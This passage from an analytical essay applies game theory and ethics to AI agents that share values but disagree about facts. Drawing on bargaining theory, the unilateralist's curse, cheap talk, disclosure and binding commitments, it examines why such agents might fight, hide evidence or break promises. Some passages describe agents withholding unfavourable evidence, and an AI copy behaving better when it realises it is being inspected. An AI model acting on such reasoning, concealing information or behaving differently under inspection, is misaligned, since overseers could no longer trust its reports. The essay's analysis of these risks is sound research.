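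Miscoordination, which Clifton adds to Fearon's list, could also start a fight over the launch. Suppose A commits to fighting unless the lottery gives the launch at least a 75 per cent chance, and B commits to fighting unless the chance is at most 30 per cent, because each expects the other to ask for less. Both numbers lie inside the range, so either agent would have done better to accept the other's demand than to fight. Clifton argues that, with a few implausible exceptions, agents who maximise expected utility end up in costly conflict only because of private information, inability to commit or miscoordination. Agents that are better at keeping promises can still miscoordinate, since they may have to make their commitments before they know each other's.

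Delay can have a similar cause. *Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty* (Friedenberg, 2019) shows that bargainers who know everything about each other's payoffs and options may still reach agreement late, just because they are unsure how the other would respond to a surprise move.

### Bargaining when each side expects to do well

Economists have a separate theory of bargainers who know they disagree and keep their own beliefs. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010) reviews this theory, starting with a lawsuit. Suppose the defendant must pay 100 if she loses, and a trial costs each side 15. The plaintiff thinks he has an 80 per cent chance of winning, so he won't settle for less than 80 − 15 = 65. The defendant thinks his chance is 40 per cent, so she won't pay more than 40 + 15 = 55, and they go to court. In general, no settlement satisfies both sides if the plaintiff's estimate of his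 chance of winning exceeds the defendant's by more than the total cost of the trial divided by the damages.

Going to trial leaves both sides worse off, whatever the verdict, but by their own estimates no settlement would have been better for both. In the launch case, by contrast, A and B both prefer a coin toss to fighting as long as they agree on who would win. If each is 90 per cent sure of winning, the launch becomes like the lawsuit, because no lottery suits both, although a perfect test still does.

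In *Bargaining without a Common Prior*, Yildiz proves that greater optimism on both sides does not always prolong a fight. In his model, two players divide a dollar that shrinks while they argue. Each day one of them makes an offer, and each player is sure that he will make every future offer.

Suppose two players are dividing a dollar that will be worth 60 cents tomorrow and nothing after that. Whoever makes the offer tomorrow can take all 60 cents, because the other player gets nothing by refusing. Each player expects to make that offer, so each demands at least 60 cents today. Their demands add up to more than a dollar, so they cannot agree today.

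Now suppose the bargaining lasts four days and the dollar loses 40 per cent of its value each day. On the third day, each player is again sure of taking everything on the last day, so they would not agree. On the second day, waiting for the last day is worth 0.36 of a dollar to each player, so whoever makes the offer must leave the other 0.36 and can keep only 0.64. On the first day, the prospect of that 0.64 is worth 0.384 to each player. The dollar is enough to give both players that much today, so they agree at once.

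If both sides will still be optimistic later, neither will concede much then, so being the one who makes the offer will be worth little and there is little reason to wait for the chance. Yildiz proves that players who will remain optimistic for long enough agree immediately.

He also says the result can fail, because optimistic players may wait if they expect to get something better outside the negotiation, such as a court judgment. They may also wait for new evidence, because each believes he is right and expects the evidence to persuade the other. In Yildiz's review, waiting for such evidence can use up about 17 per cent of what is at stake, and waiting for a deadline can use up about half.

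All these players want the larger share for themselves, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to agents with shared values, but the reason for waiting still does. A thinks a perfect test is 90 per cent likely to prove it right, while B thinks the test is 80 per cent likely to prove A wrong, so both are happy to wait for the result. Waiting is sensible if the delay would do the project little harm. But if the project loses its value in the meantime, both may suffer that loss over an argument that at most one of them can win.

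### Letting the other side try its plan

*Experimentation and Persuasion in Political Organizations* (Hirsch, 2016) models a principal, such as the head of a government agency, and an agent who works for her. They share a goal but disagree about which policy will achieve it. She has the authority to decide, so they do not fight over control, but he has little motivation to carry out a policy that he expects to fail.

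She therefore often lets him carry out his policy. He then works harder, which also makes the outcome more informative. If he had worked half-heartedly on her policy and it had failed, neither could tell whether the policy or his lack of effort was to blame. Sometimes she lets him carry out his policy even though she is certain that it is wrong, because its failure will convince him.

The launch example shows why letting the other side try its plan can be rational. Suppose B is certain the project will fail, and A can first try it at a tenth of the scale. B expects to lose 10 from the trial and 70 from a fight (half of 100, plus 20). B should let A try and fail, provided A will take a small failure as evidence about the full project. An AI agent that worked equally hard on any plan would not need the motivation, but it could still learn from the failure. This method does not work if the first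 failure would be a disaster.

### When shared aims do prevent a Prisoner's Dilemma

A and B are in a Prisoner's Dilemma only because their probabilities differ. *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists* (Tilley, 1999) describes two fully informed players who each give equal weight to their own money and to the other's satisfaction from money. They therefore value every outcome alike and do not face the dilemma.

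A small change in the weights is enough to bring the dilemma back. Suppose each player weights his own money at 0.45 and the other's at 0.55. If both cooperate, each receives $20, and if both defect, each receives $19. If only one defects, he receives nothing and the other receives $40. Defecting alone is then worth 0.55 × 40 = 22, more than the 20 from mutual cooperation. If the other player defects, defecting as well is worth 19, and cooperating is worth only 0.45 × 40 = 18. Both therefore defect because they care more about the other's money than their own, and each gets an outcome he values at 19 instead of 20.

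Even the equal weights don't guarantee a good result. In another of Tilley's games, each player chooses C or D. If they make the same choice, both receive $9. If they choose differently, the one who chose C receives $10 and the other nothing. Two selfish players both choose C, since it pays more whatever the other does. Two altruists with equal weights value a match at 9 and a mismatch at 5. They don't care which letter they match on, so neither can work out which to choose. They may choose differently and do worse than the selfish pair.

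Donald Regan made a more general point of this kind in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). In his example, two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. The result is worth 10 if both press, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. If neither presses, each is doing the best he can given what the other is doing, but they miss the best outcome. Regan concluded that it isn't enough for each person to do what is best given how others behave. He proposed that people who want the best outcome should first find out who else is willing to cooperate, and then carry out the best joint plan.

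Whiff and Poof need only a short conversation, because they have no reason to lie and, once they have agreed to press, no reason to break the agreement. But if A and B make the same agreement about the launch, B still believes that keeping it will reduce the common good by 60.

### The unilateralist's curse

Agents with a common aim can also do harm without fighting if each can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the air. Nineteen decide the risks are too great, but the twentieth thinks the benefits are greater and goes ahead.

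In the model, each agent estimates the value of an act with some random error and acts if its estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an agent wrongly acts when its error is greater than 1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. With five agents who err independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42 per cent, so at least one acts about 58 per cent of the time. With twenty agents, at least one acts about 97 per cent of the time.

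The group in the model acts too often because its most optimistic member decides for everyone, even though no agent is selfish or biased. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

The numbers depend on the errors being independent. Five copies of one AI model that saw the same data and made the same error would act 16 per cent of the time, like a single agent. Five models from different developers would be closer to 58 per cent.

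The curse also works in reverse. If any one agent can block a plan, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group does too little. Bostrom and colleagues mention the veto in the United Nations Security Council, though vetoes often reflect national interests as well. If some agents can start a project and others can undo it, the authors think a wasteful tug-of-war might follow. The launch example is such a tug-of-war, because A can start the project and B can try to stop it.

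"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a general remedy, a "principle of conformity", under which agents in this situation should act alone less often. One way to follow it is to share information and discuss the decision, but talking may be slow, or the agents may not know who the others are. And when the decision is whether to publish something dangerous, telling the other agents about it may do the damage.

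Agents who can't talk can still allow for the unilateralist's curse. Each should estimate the act's value on the assumption that nobody else thinks it is a good idea. Suppose the value of possible acts averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. In a group of two, an agent should then act only if its own estimate is above 0.54, and in a group of four, only if it is above 1. With four agents and a true value of −1, this lowers the chance that someone acts from about 50 to about 9 per cent. The group also misses some good opportunities, since the chance that someone acts when the true value is +1 falls from nearly 100 to 94 per cent. To make this calculation, each agent has to know roughly how many others there are and how large their errors tend to be, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do it.

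The agents can also keep their own opinions and let someone else decide, which "The Unilateralist's Curse" sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest member decides would remove the bias, but not that member's own errors. A majority vote does better. With five agents and a true value of −1, at least three vote for the act only about 3 per cent of the time. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The suspension held until a conference agreed on guidelines the following year.

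It is unclear who should have a vote. If only those able to act can vote, this leaves out everyone who thought the act was a bad idea and so never acquired the means. It may also leave out millions of people the act would affect.

A more basic objection is that people who acted alone have often turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves with the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would do harm, so he would have lost a vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues admit it is not clear that their principle would have made things better in past cases. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes this as a concession that the historical record does not support their principle.

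They reply that we may remember the successes of people who acted alone better than the failures, and that deference to authority may have held people back so strongly in the past that the curse pushed them towards the right amount of independent action. If so, the principle is useful only where no such pressure exists. It is hard to say whether a group of AI agents would be too deferential or not deferential enough, which could depend on how their developers trained them.

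The model also assumes that every agent that accepts the rule will follow it, even after losing the vote. But if an outvoted agent is sure enough of its estimate and has a fair chance of getting its way by force, it will conclude, like the loser of the coin toss, that following the rule would harm the common good more than breaking it.

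## Private information and the problem of being believed

An agent that thinks another is about to harm the common good can try to explain why before fighting, but this works only if the other agent has reason to believe the explanation. Suppose B alone controls the gate in the dam, and A alone has the radar. If it is common knowledge that they have the same values and the same prior, B can take A's word. A wants B to do whatever B would do if it knew the truth, so A has nothing to gain by misleading B.

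Game theorists call this cheap talk, meaning messages that take no effort to send, prove nothing and bind nobody. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much an informed party can convey this way when its aims differ from the listener's. Suppose the right amount to lower the reservoir is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 centimetres, and only A knows it. B wants to lower the reservoir by that amount, but A always wants 10 centimetres more.

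If B believed exact figures, A would add 10 to each. B would learn to subtract 10, and A would add more. B can still believe a vaguer claim from A, that the right amount is below 30 or that it is above 30. B then lowers the water by 15 or by 65. When the right amount is exactly 30, A wants 40, which is 25 away from both, so A has no reason to lie whether the right amount is above or below 30. If A wanted at least 25 centimetres more than B, nothing it said would be credible. As the difference in aims shrinks, A can credibly make more precise claims, and when there is no difference it can report the exact figure.

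Even if two agents, A and B, have the same aims, they need to understand each other. If B ignores everything A says, A has no reason to choose its words carefully, which gives B no reason to start listening. Every cheap-talk game has such an equilibrium, but A and B could easily avoid it if they share a language.

### Why an honest aim can lead to selective evidence

Suppose instead that A and B have the same values but different priors. A thinks B's prior is mistaken, so A expects B to draw the wrong conclusion even from accurate evidence. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, studied an adviser and a decision maker in this position. The adviser may or may not obtain a piece of evidence. He cannot forge it, but he can hide it and say he found nothing.

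Suppose B initially believes it should lower the water by 100 centimetres, while A believes 140 is right. Each knows the other's view. A radar reading is as informative as either agent's initial view, so after seeing one, each agent settles on the point halfway between its initial view and the reading. If the reading is 80, B chooses 90 and A would choose 110. Their preferred choices differ by 20 centimetres whatever the reading, so A has the same reason to mislead B as if it simply wanted more water released.

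Suppose also that A has an even chance of getting no reading, and that B expects readings to average 100 with a standard deviation of 40. Che and Kartik prove that such a game has only one equilibrium. With these numbers, A hides every reading between about 10 and 90, and B lowers the water by about 95 when A is silent.

| Radar reading | What B does if A shows it | What A would do | What B does if A is silent | A's choice |
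|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 110 | 130 | 95 | Show |
| 80 | 90 | 110 | 95 | Hide |
| 40 | 70 | 90 | 95 | Hide |
| 0 | 50 | 70 | 95 | Show |

If A's reading is 0, A shows it, because even A then thinks that 95 is far too much. When A is silent, B chooses 95 instead of 100 because it suspects that A is hiding a low reading. Che and Kartik call this the "prejudicial effect", and it also penalises an adviser who really has found nothing. The further apart the two starting views are, the more suspicious the listener is of the adviser's silence.

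B will also expect A to be much less candid than A expects to be. A expects high readings, so it thinks it will hide only about 10 per cent of those it gets. B expects lower readings and thinks A will hide about 39 per cent, although each has calculated correctly from its own prior.

If A could also alter a reading at some loss to itself, Che and Kartik expect A to alter the reading more when the evidence is weak and when the agents' opinions differ widely, and B to discount it more in response. B may also doubt A's competence. It would then treat a surprising reading partly as a sign that A's equipment is bad, so it would least trust the evidence most likely to change its mind.

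Better evidence reduces the problem. As the radar becomes more accurate, the two agents' conclusions move closer together, whatever they believed at first, so A has less to gain by hiding readings. In the limit, A shows every reading it gets. A conclusive test therefore settles the dispute, and the agents can trust each other to report the result.

A difference of opinion can also help, because it gives an adviser more reason to look for evidence. Any adviser wants evidence because it reduces uncertainty, but one who disagrees with the decision maker also expects it to persuade her. In the model, the loss from a decision is the square of its distance from the right one. If everyone can see the readings, A expects the disagreement to add 40² = 1,600 to the loss without a reading and 20² = 400 with one. A therefore expects a reading to reduce the loss by 1,200 more than an adviser with B's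 opinion would. Che and Kartik prove that a decision maker does better with an adviser who disagrees with her slightly than with one who fully agrees, because the benefit of the extra effort outweighs the harm from the little evidence that such an adviser hides.

Che and Kartik also find that an adviser who makes the decision himself investigates less, since he no longer has anyone to persuade. In Hirsch's model, by contrast, the agent works harder when he gets the policy he wants. The difference is that Hirsch's agent works to carry out a policy, while Che and Kartik's adviser works to find out which policy is right.

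An adviser who shares the decision maker's opinion but has different values has no extra incentive to seek public evidence, because he does not expect it to move her towards what he wants. So if A pushes for a test whose result B will see, that is some sign that they disagree about facts rather than values. It isn't proof, because an adviser who differs in both opinion and values, and expects the evidence to support what he already wants, is even keener to have the test.

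### Doubt about the other's values

So far, B has known that A means well. Now suppose an agent isn't sure whether the other is good or hostile, and must decide whether to hold back or strike first, for example by locking the other out of the controls.

| | The other holds back | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | −10 |
| Strike | 3 | −2 |

A hostile agent always strikes. If good agents always hold back and the other agent is hostile with probability h, holding back is worth 4(1 − h) − 10h to a good agent and striking is worth 3(1 − h) − 2h. A good agent therefore strikes once h is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Striking leaves it 1 worse off if the other agent is good, but 8 better off if the other is hostile.

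Now suppose the agent thinks hostility only 5 per cent likely, which is too low to make it strike on its own. The other agent, if good, may have the same fear. If a fraction f of good agents strike out of distrust, the chance of being struck is 0.05 + 0.95f, which exceeds the 1/9 threshold for striking when f is above about 6.4 per cent. Two good agents can then attack each other even though each is 95 per cent sure that the other is good.

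This calculation assumes that a strike by a good agent does as much harm as a strike by a hostile one. That could not be right if the two good agents shared probabilities as well as values, because an outcome in which one strikes and the other holds back would be worth 3 to both. An agent would do better to let a frightened friend lock it out (3) than to strike as well (−2), so the fear would not spread. The assumption makes sense if each agent expects the other's plan to be a disaster, as in the launch example. Being locked out by a well-meaning agent with the wrong plan may then look as bad as being locked out by an enemy. Agents who disagree about facts are therefore more exposed to this fear than agents who only doubt each other's motives.

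### How a small fear can spread

In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) show that fear can spread even when the chance that a state is hostile is far below 5 per cent. In their model, two states each decide whether to build new weapons. Nearly every kind of state would most like both to refrain, but would rather build than be the only one without the weapons. Each state knows only its own cost of building.

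Suppose a state's cost of building weapons is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, being the only one unarmed costs 12, and being the only one armed brings a gain of 0.1. The 1 per cent of states whose cost is below 0.1 build whatever they expect the other to do. A 1 per cent chance of facing one of them is enough to make states with costs up to about 0.22 build. Now 2.2 per cent of states build, so those with costs up to about 0.36 build too. After seventeen such steps, every state builds, even those with the highest costs. The only equilibrium is an arms race, although every state would have preferred that neither built.

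Whether the fear spreads to every state depends on how many states have low costs of arming. Let F(c) be the share of states whose cost is at most c, and d the loss from being the only one unarmed. If F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost, an arms race is certain, no matter how few states would arm regardless of what others do. If low-cost states are rare enough that this condition fails, and the gain from being the only one armed is small, there is also an equilibrium in which some states do not arm. In the example of good and hostile agents, all good agents had the same payoffs, so the fear could not spread from slightly less peaceful agents to more peaceful ones. With a 5 per cent chance of hostility, all the good agents holding back would have been an equilibrium.

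The spiral requires distrust on both sides. Baliga and Sjöström point out that it cannot start if one side's preferences are common knowledge. If everyone knows that A is peaceful, B has little reason to arm against it. A knows this, so it only has to worry about the small chance that B is truly hostile. A single agent whose aims others could check might therefore be enough to prevent the spiral.

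### Reassurance

Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which talk helps, even though a hostile state would also claim to be peaceful. Before deciding whether to build weapons, each state announces that it is a dove or a hawk. The most dangerous states, which have the lowest costs of building, say "dove" because they want the other side to stay unarmed. Ordinary peaceful states also say "dove". States in between say "hawk" because they care most about matching the other side's choice. If both say "hawk", neither builds, and if their announcements differ, both build.

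When both states claim to be doves, each learns that the other is not in the group between ordinary states and the few that would build weapons regardless. Fear of those few had spread to ordinary states through the group in between. An ordinary state now has to fear only the states that would build regardless, and it takes the risk of not building. If such states are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

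Ordinary states are still sometimes deceived. In 1935, Britain signed a naval agreement with Germany that limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one, but Hitler never intended to keep it. The method also fails if striking first brings a large advantage, because the game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma. It doesn't help with false alarms either. In a model by Schelling, each side fears that the other will attack because of a faulty warning, and statements about aims cannot fix the warning system.

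The political scientist Andrew Kydd has studied how states prove their intentions through their actions. In his 1997 model, as Baliga and Sjöström describe it, "greedy" states want war, "security seekers" want peace, and each state can learn about the other from how much the other arms at first. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd looks at gestures that require a state to give up more than an untrustworthy state would sacrifice just to win the other's trust. He applies this idea to the Soviet concessions at the end of the Cold War.

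In the example of good and hostile agents, a good agent gains 6 if mutual restraint (4) replaces a mutual strike (−2). Suppose a hostile agent would gain 8 by catching the other off guard. If a gesture lowers either kind of agent's payoff by 5, both would make it, so it doesn't show which kind an agent is. A gesture that lowers a good agent's payoff by 5 and a hostile agent's by 9 is convincing, because only a good agent would still gain overall. Giving up the means of attack may be such a gesture, because a hostile agent has more use for them.

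Agents that share values have a harder time convincing each other of this when they disagree about facts. If A expects B's plan to be a disaster, A will want to keep the means to stop it, even though A shares B's values. A could lose as much by giving up those means as a hostile agent would. A's refusal would then look like evidence of hostility, when it only reflects A's opinion of the plan.

### Whether both sides can rationally expect to win

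Private information about strength has led to a separate dispute over whether wars begin because both sides are confident of winning, as historians often say. In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argue that this cannot happen between rational leaders with a common prior if a fight needs the consent of both. Their reasoning resembles Aumann's. An opponent willing to fight must have some reason for confidence, and each side should take this into account before agreeing to fight.

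Let A and B each have a strength from 1 to 10, with all strengths equally likely, and let each know only its own. The stronger agent wins a fight, equals have an even chance, and either agent can avoid the fight by choosing a binding coin toss. An agent of strength 7 would beat most opponents, but it will fight only those who also refuse the toss, and they tend to be strong. Suppose only agents of strength 7 or more fight. The agent of strength 7 then never meets a weaker opponent, so it wins less than half the time and would do better with the toss. Once it drops out, the same is true of the agent of strength 8, and then of the agent of strength 9. Even an agent of strength 10 then gains nothing by fighting, since it could only fight its equal.

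Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar reply in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that this depends on assuming that either side can impose a fixed settlement. In a crisis, the sides usually have to bargain over the terms, and one may demand more than the other will accept. Slantchev and Tarar show that in a standard bargaining model, war happens exactly when both sides are too optimistic.

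Suppose A and B each consider their own plan to be worth 100 more than the other's, and each loses 10 by fighting. B wins a fight 80 per cent of the time if it is strong and 20 per cent of the time if it is weak. B knows which it is, but A considers the two equally likely and so gives itself an even chance of winning. A can demand that they choose between the plans by lottery, and B must either accept or fight. A weak B would accept a lottery that gives A's plan up to a 90 per cent chance, but a strong B would accept at most 30 per cent.

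A is certain to get 30 if it demands 30 per cent. If it demands 90 per cent, it gets 90 if B is weak and 10 if B is strong and fights (20 minus the cost), an average of 50. So A demands 90 per cent, and a strong B fights. At that point A puts its chance of winning at 50 per cent and B puts its own at 80, so no lottery would give both agents as much as they expect from fighting. A cannot solve this by promising to lower its demand if B refuses, because a weak B would then refuse as well.

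Both arguments are sound, but they differ over which game resembles a real crisis. A and B can each end a fight by yielding, but neither can impose a compromise, so Slantchev and Tarar's version seems closer to their case. Fey and Ramsay's result also needs the common prior. If A thinks B's confidence comes from a mistaken prior about who is stronger, A learns little from B's willingness to fight. Baliga and Sjöström (2013), in *Bargaining and War*, make a related point about the economic principle that rational parties who bargain freely will find the best joint outcome. The principle holds only under certain assumptions, including that the parties can compensate each other and have complete information.

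### When proof makes everyone reveal what they know

A strong B could avoid the fight if it could prove its strength. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which an agent can stay silent but cannot lie. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that in some situations of this kind, all private information comes out even though no one is required to reveal it.

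Suppose B's strength is again a number from 1 to 10, B can prove it, and A will offer better terms the stronger it thinks B is. If A treated a silent B as average, 5.5, then every B of strength 6 or more would show its proof. A silent B would then have a strength of 5 or less, which averages 3, so a B of strength 4 or 5 would also show its proof. By the same reasoning, a B of strength 3 would do so next, and then a B of strength 2, so A would conclude that a silent B has strength 1. Economists call this unravelling.

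A can infer from B's silence that B is hiding something only if A knows that B has proof to show. In Che and Kartik's model, the adviser may have found nothing, which gives him an excuse for silence even when he is withholding evidence. An agent with limited computing power might have the same excuse if it could not prove facts about itself even when it wanted to.

Unravelling can also fail if an agent is worse off when the other side knows its private information. In the launch example, A expects 20 from a fight. If B learned this and could make a final offer, it would offer a lottery that gave the launch just over a 25 per cent chance, the least that A would accept. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies disclosure by agents that would get only the minimum they would accept if the other side knew everything about them. It finds that an agent that can prove what it is may end up worse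 off than one that cannot. A might therefore prefer that nobody build tools for such proof.

A more serious obstacle arises when the proof exposes a weakness that the other agent can repair. Suppose B is sure that it has a 90 per cent chance of winning the fight over the launch, but A has found a flaw in B's defences that raises A's chance from 10 to 70 per cent. A will accept only a lottery that gives the launch more than a 45 per cent chance, and B only one that gives it less than about 43 per cent, so no lottery is acceptable to both. A could correct B's mistake by showing it the flaw, but B would then repair it, and A would be back at 10 per cent and have to yield. A therefore keeps the flaw secret, and they fight.

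### Disclosure on conditions

Clifton suggests that an agent in A's position should offer the information in return for a promise about how the other will use it. For the launch, this would go as follows:

1. B binds itself not to repair the flaw or otherwise use what it learns against A until they have settled the dispute.
2. Both bind themselves to a lottery in which each plan has the same chance as its supporter would have had in a fight.
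3. A shows B the flaw and proves that its chance of winning is 70 per cent.
4. They hold a lottery that gives the launch a 70 per cent chance, and the loser complies.

The lottery is worth 56 to A and −42 to B, while the fight would have been worth 36 to A and −62 to B. B can safely agree to the lottery before it sees the proof, because the lottery leaves B 20 better off than a fight would, whatever the odds turn out to be.

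In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2022), Anthony DiGiovanni and Clifton give a general version for computer programs that can read each other. Each agent submits a program to act for it. The program first checks whether the other agent's program would also reveal its information and keep to the bargain. If so, both reveal what they know and carry out the outcome agreed for that combination of facts. If not, the program reveals nothing and responds less cooperatively. An agent therefore can't obtain the other's private information by submitting a program that would break the bargain.

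Two programs that each simulate the other before acting could go on simulating forever. The paper builds on a known solution, in which each program has a small probability at every step of ending the simulation and cooperating.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents who can both disclose their private information and make conditional commitments always have an equilibrium without waste. Clifton concludes that if agents who can make such commitments still fight over private information, it must be because they cannot disclose it in this way. The theorem does not guarantee that agents will choose this equilibrium, since they could submit programs designed for different bargains. The result also requires the promises in the first two steps to be binding.

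### Letting the other side inspect a copy

People have only crude versions of this method. A government can send inspectors, but they remember what they saw, and opening its archives doesn't reveal what its leaders are thinking. Clifton proposes that AI agents make copies of themselves and let the copies examine each other. The copies would report back only what their originals need to reach a bargain, such as the odds for the lottery, so the flaw in B's defences would stay secret.

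The same inspection might settle doubts about values. B could run a copy of A through thousands of simulated disputes and see whether it ever attacked a friendly agent first. B could also check what evidence A had gathered and whether A had hidden any.

B has to be sure that the copy matches the agent it is dealing with, and that A has no other instructions stored elsewhere. A copy that realizes it is being inspected may behave better than the original would. Reading an agent's aims directly from its internal workings would avoid this, but researchers have only partial methods for doing so with neural networks. The copies also need somewhere to meet that neither side can tamper with or eavesdrop on.

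Clifton gives three further reasons why even very capable agents might be unable to verify each other's private information. They may become able to start destructive fights before they can inspect each other properly. Agents that redesign themselves to be easier to inspect might fall behind their rivals in the meantime. And some facts may be too complex to summarise. If the only way to find out how willing a large system is to fight is to simulate what it would do in many situations, inspection may be impractical, and the inspector may still not know whether it has seen everything.

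Clifton warns that small improvements in disclosure might increase the losses from conflict, even if perfect disclosure would remove one cause of conflict. For example, an agent that could prove its strength but not its good intentions might frighten the other into striking first.

If the agents disagreed only because they had different priors, even a complete inspection would not end the disagreement, though it would leave them with no reason to distrust each other's motives.

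## Commitments: how they settle such disputes and how they cause them

If A and B still disagree about the launch after sharing everything they know, both would rather toss a coin than fight. But whichever loses the toss expects to do more good by breaking its promise to accept the result. Better intentions would not help, because the loser would break its promise to protect the common good rather than to help itself, as a selfish agent would.

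Philosophers have debated a similar problem about act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if no alternative would have better consequences. D. H. Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that people who always followed this principle correctly would lose the benefits of making promises and even of telling each other the truth. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* explains his argument. A promise is useful only if the listener expects the speaker to keep it. A perfect act-utilitarian keeps a promise only when that does the most good, which depends on whether the listener is relying on it. The listener has no reason to rely on it unless she thinks the speaker expects her to, and he has no reason to expect that unless he thinks she has a reason to rely on it, so neither has grounds to go first.

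David Lewis replied in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972) that Hodgson tacitly limits his utilitarians to the premises he gives them, whereas real agents know other things. If A has reported its radar readings accurately for years, B will expect the next report to be accurate too. Because B will act on the report, an accurate one does the most good, so A can send it and still follow its principle.

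Lewis's reply works when both sides will still want to do what they said. The loser of the coin toss, however, thinks that keeping its promise will do harm even though the other side is relying on it. The philosopher Peter Singer suggested that utilitarians could treat a promise as a sincere prediction that they will do something as long as it seems best, which they expect it will. The handout's objection is that such a promise is less useful than an ordinary one. For the launch it would be useless, because B could honestly predict only that it will comply if it wins.

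A and B might still keep the promise to avoid fighting over later disputes. Suppose similar disputes may follow, and one broken promise means that the agents will fight over all of them. Each later toss is worth 20 more to each agent than a fight. Whichever agent loses this toss could gain by breaking its promise: A would gain 20 and B would gain 10. A therefore complies if the chance of another dispute after each one is above 50 per cent, and B complies if it is above 33 per cent.

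Hodgson also argued against this sort of solution, and Regan examines his argument at length in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*. The argument concerns a utilitarian dictator, Rex, who wants to deter a known number of possible crimes. Punishing the last one would deter nobody, so Rex wouldn't punish it. Everyone can foresee this, so punishing the second-last crime would deter nobody either, and so on back to the first. By the same reasoning, A and B would break their promise in the last dispute, and therefore in all the earlier ones.

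Regan replies that Hodgson assumes nothing Rex does can change what people expect. If criminals who see Rex punish an early crime start to expect more punishment, punishing it does some good. If their expectations cannot change, punishment is pointless and a utilitarian is right to avoid it. Regan claims only that a utilitarian could keep up a practice of punishment, not that he necessarily would. A and B could likewise build trust by keeping early promises, but this may fail when one dispute matters far more than all the later ones combined.

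Before the toss, both agents would prefer to be the kind that complies. The handout compares this to love for one's children, which a utilitarian has reason to want even though it will sometimes make her favour them over a stranger in greater need. Hodgson thought that anyone who formed such habits would partly give up the principle. A can accept this because it expects a better outcome from a binding toss than from a fight. AI agents may also be able to change themselves in this way more easily than humans can. Clifton mentions that two AI agents could build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

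### What a binding agreement could contain

Suppose A and B build such a successor, C, and want its plan to be efficient, meaning that no other plan would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, study machines that act for several parties with different beliefs and values. They prove that a plan for two parties is efficient if it is the best plan for a single agent that gives one party's outlook some probability w of being right and the other's 1 − w. (At the extremes, when w is 0 or 1, ties may need more care.)

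Since A and B have the same values, C needs only those values and a prior that is a weighted average of theirs. If A's view has weight w, C puts the project's chance of success at

0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w

C launches if this is above 50 per cent, which requires w to be above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. A and B therefore now disagree about w, which A wants above 3/7 and B wants below it. At exactly 3/7, C is indifferent, and any lottery between launching and cancelling is efficient.

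The weight makes no difference if the perfect test that costs 5 is available, because C should then always run it. Launching without a test would be better only if C were more than 95 per cent confident, and cancelling without one only if C were less than 5 per cent confident, but any average of A's and B's views lies between 20 and 90 per cent.

The weight should also change as C learns more. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, shows that an efficient machine must give more priority over time to the party whose beliefs better predicted what the machine observes. In Critch and Russell's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. An even split is worth 20 to each. If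 the robot instead gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this plan, but a robot that kept the relative weight of their interests fixed could not carry it out.

When agents share values, the shift in priority is just ordinary updating of C's mixed prior. Suppose A thinks a delivery is 80 per cent likely to arrive on time, B thinks it is 40 per cent likely, and neither thinks it has any bearing on the launch. C initially gives their views equal weight. If the delivery is on time, A's weight rises to 2/3 and C launches. If it is late, A's weight falls to 1/4 and C cancels. A values this arrangement at 0.8 × 80 = 64 and B values it at 0.4 × (−60) = −24, so both prefer it to a coin toss, which A values at 40 and B at −30.

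Letting a late delivery decide the launch may seem absurd, since an agent that is good at predicting deliveries may know nothing about launches. Both agents expect to gain from the arrangement only because they also disagree about whether the delivery will be late, and they cannot both be right about that. A and B would do better to bet on something that bears on the project, such as how a component performs in a trial.

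Critch and Russell also assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and have stopped changing their minds in response. The plan has to bind the parties, because once the delivery has arrived, B expects the launch to do harm and would take back control of C if it could. Critch worries that, in practice, parties who find it too hard to agree on a shared machine will build separate ones that compete.

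### Why each agent wants to commit before the other

So far, both agents have wanted the commitments. But an agent can also commit to fighting unless it gets its way. Suppose the damage from a fight over the launch is 45 instead of 20. Fighting is now worth −5 to A and −75 to B, so each would rather yield than fight an opponent that is certain not to back down, which makes the game Chicken. If neither agent has committed, they toss a coin, and the loser complies without having promised to, because a fight would be worse.

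| What happens | Worth by A's estimate | Worth by B's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither commits and they toss a coin | 40 | −30 |
| Only A commits and B yields | 80 | −60 |
| Only B commits and A yields | 0 | 0 |
| Both commit and they fight | −5 | −75 |

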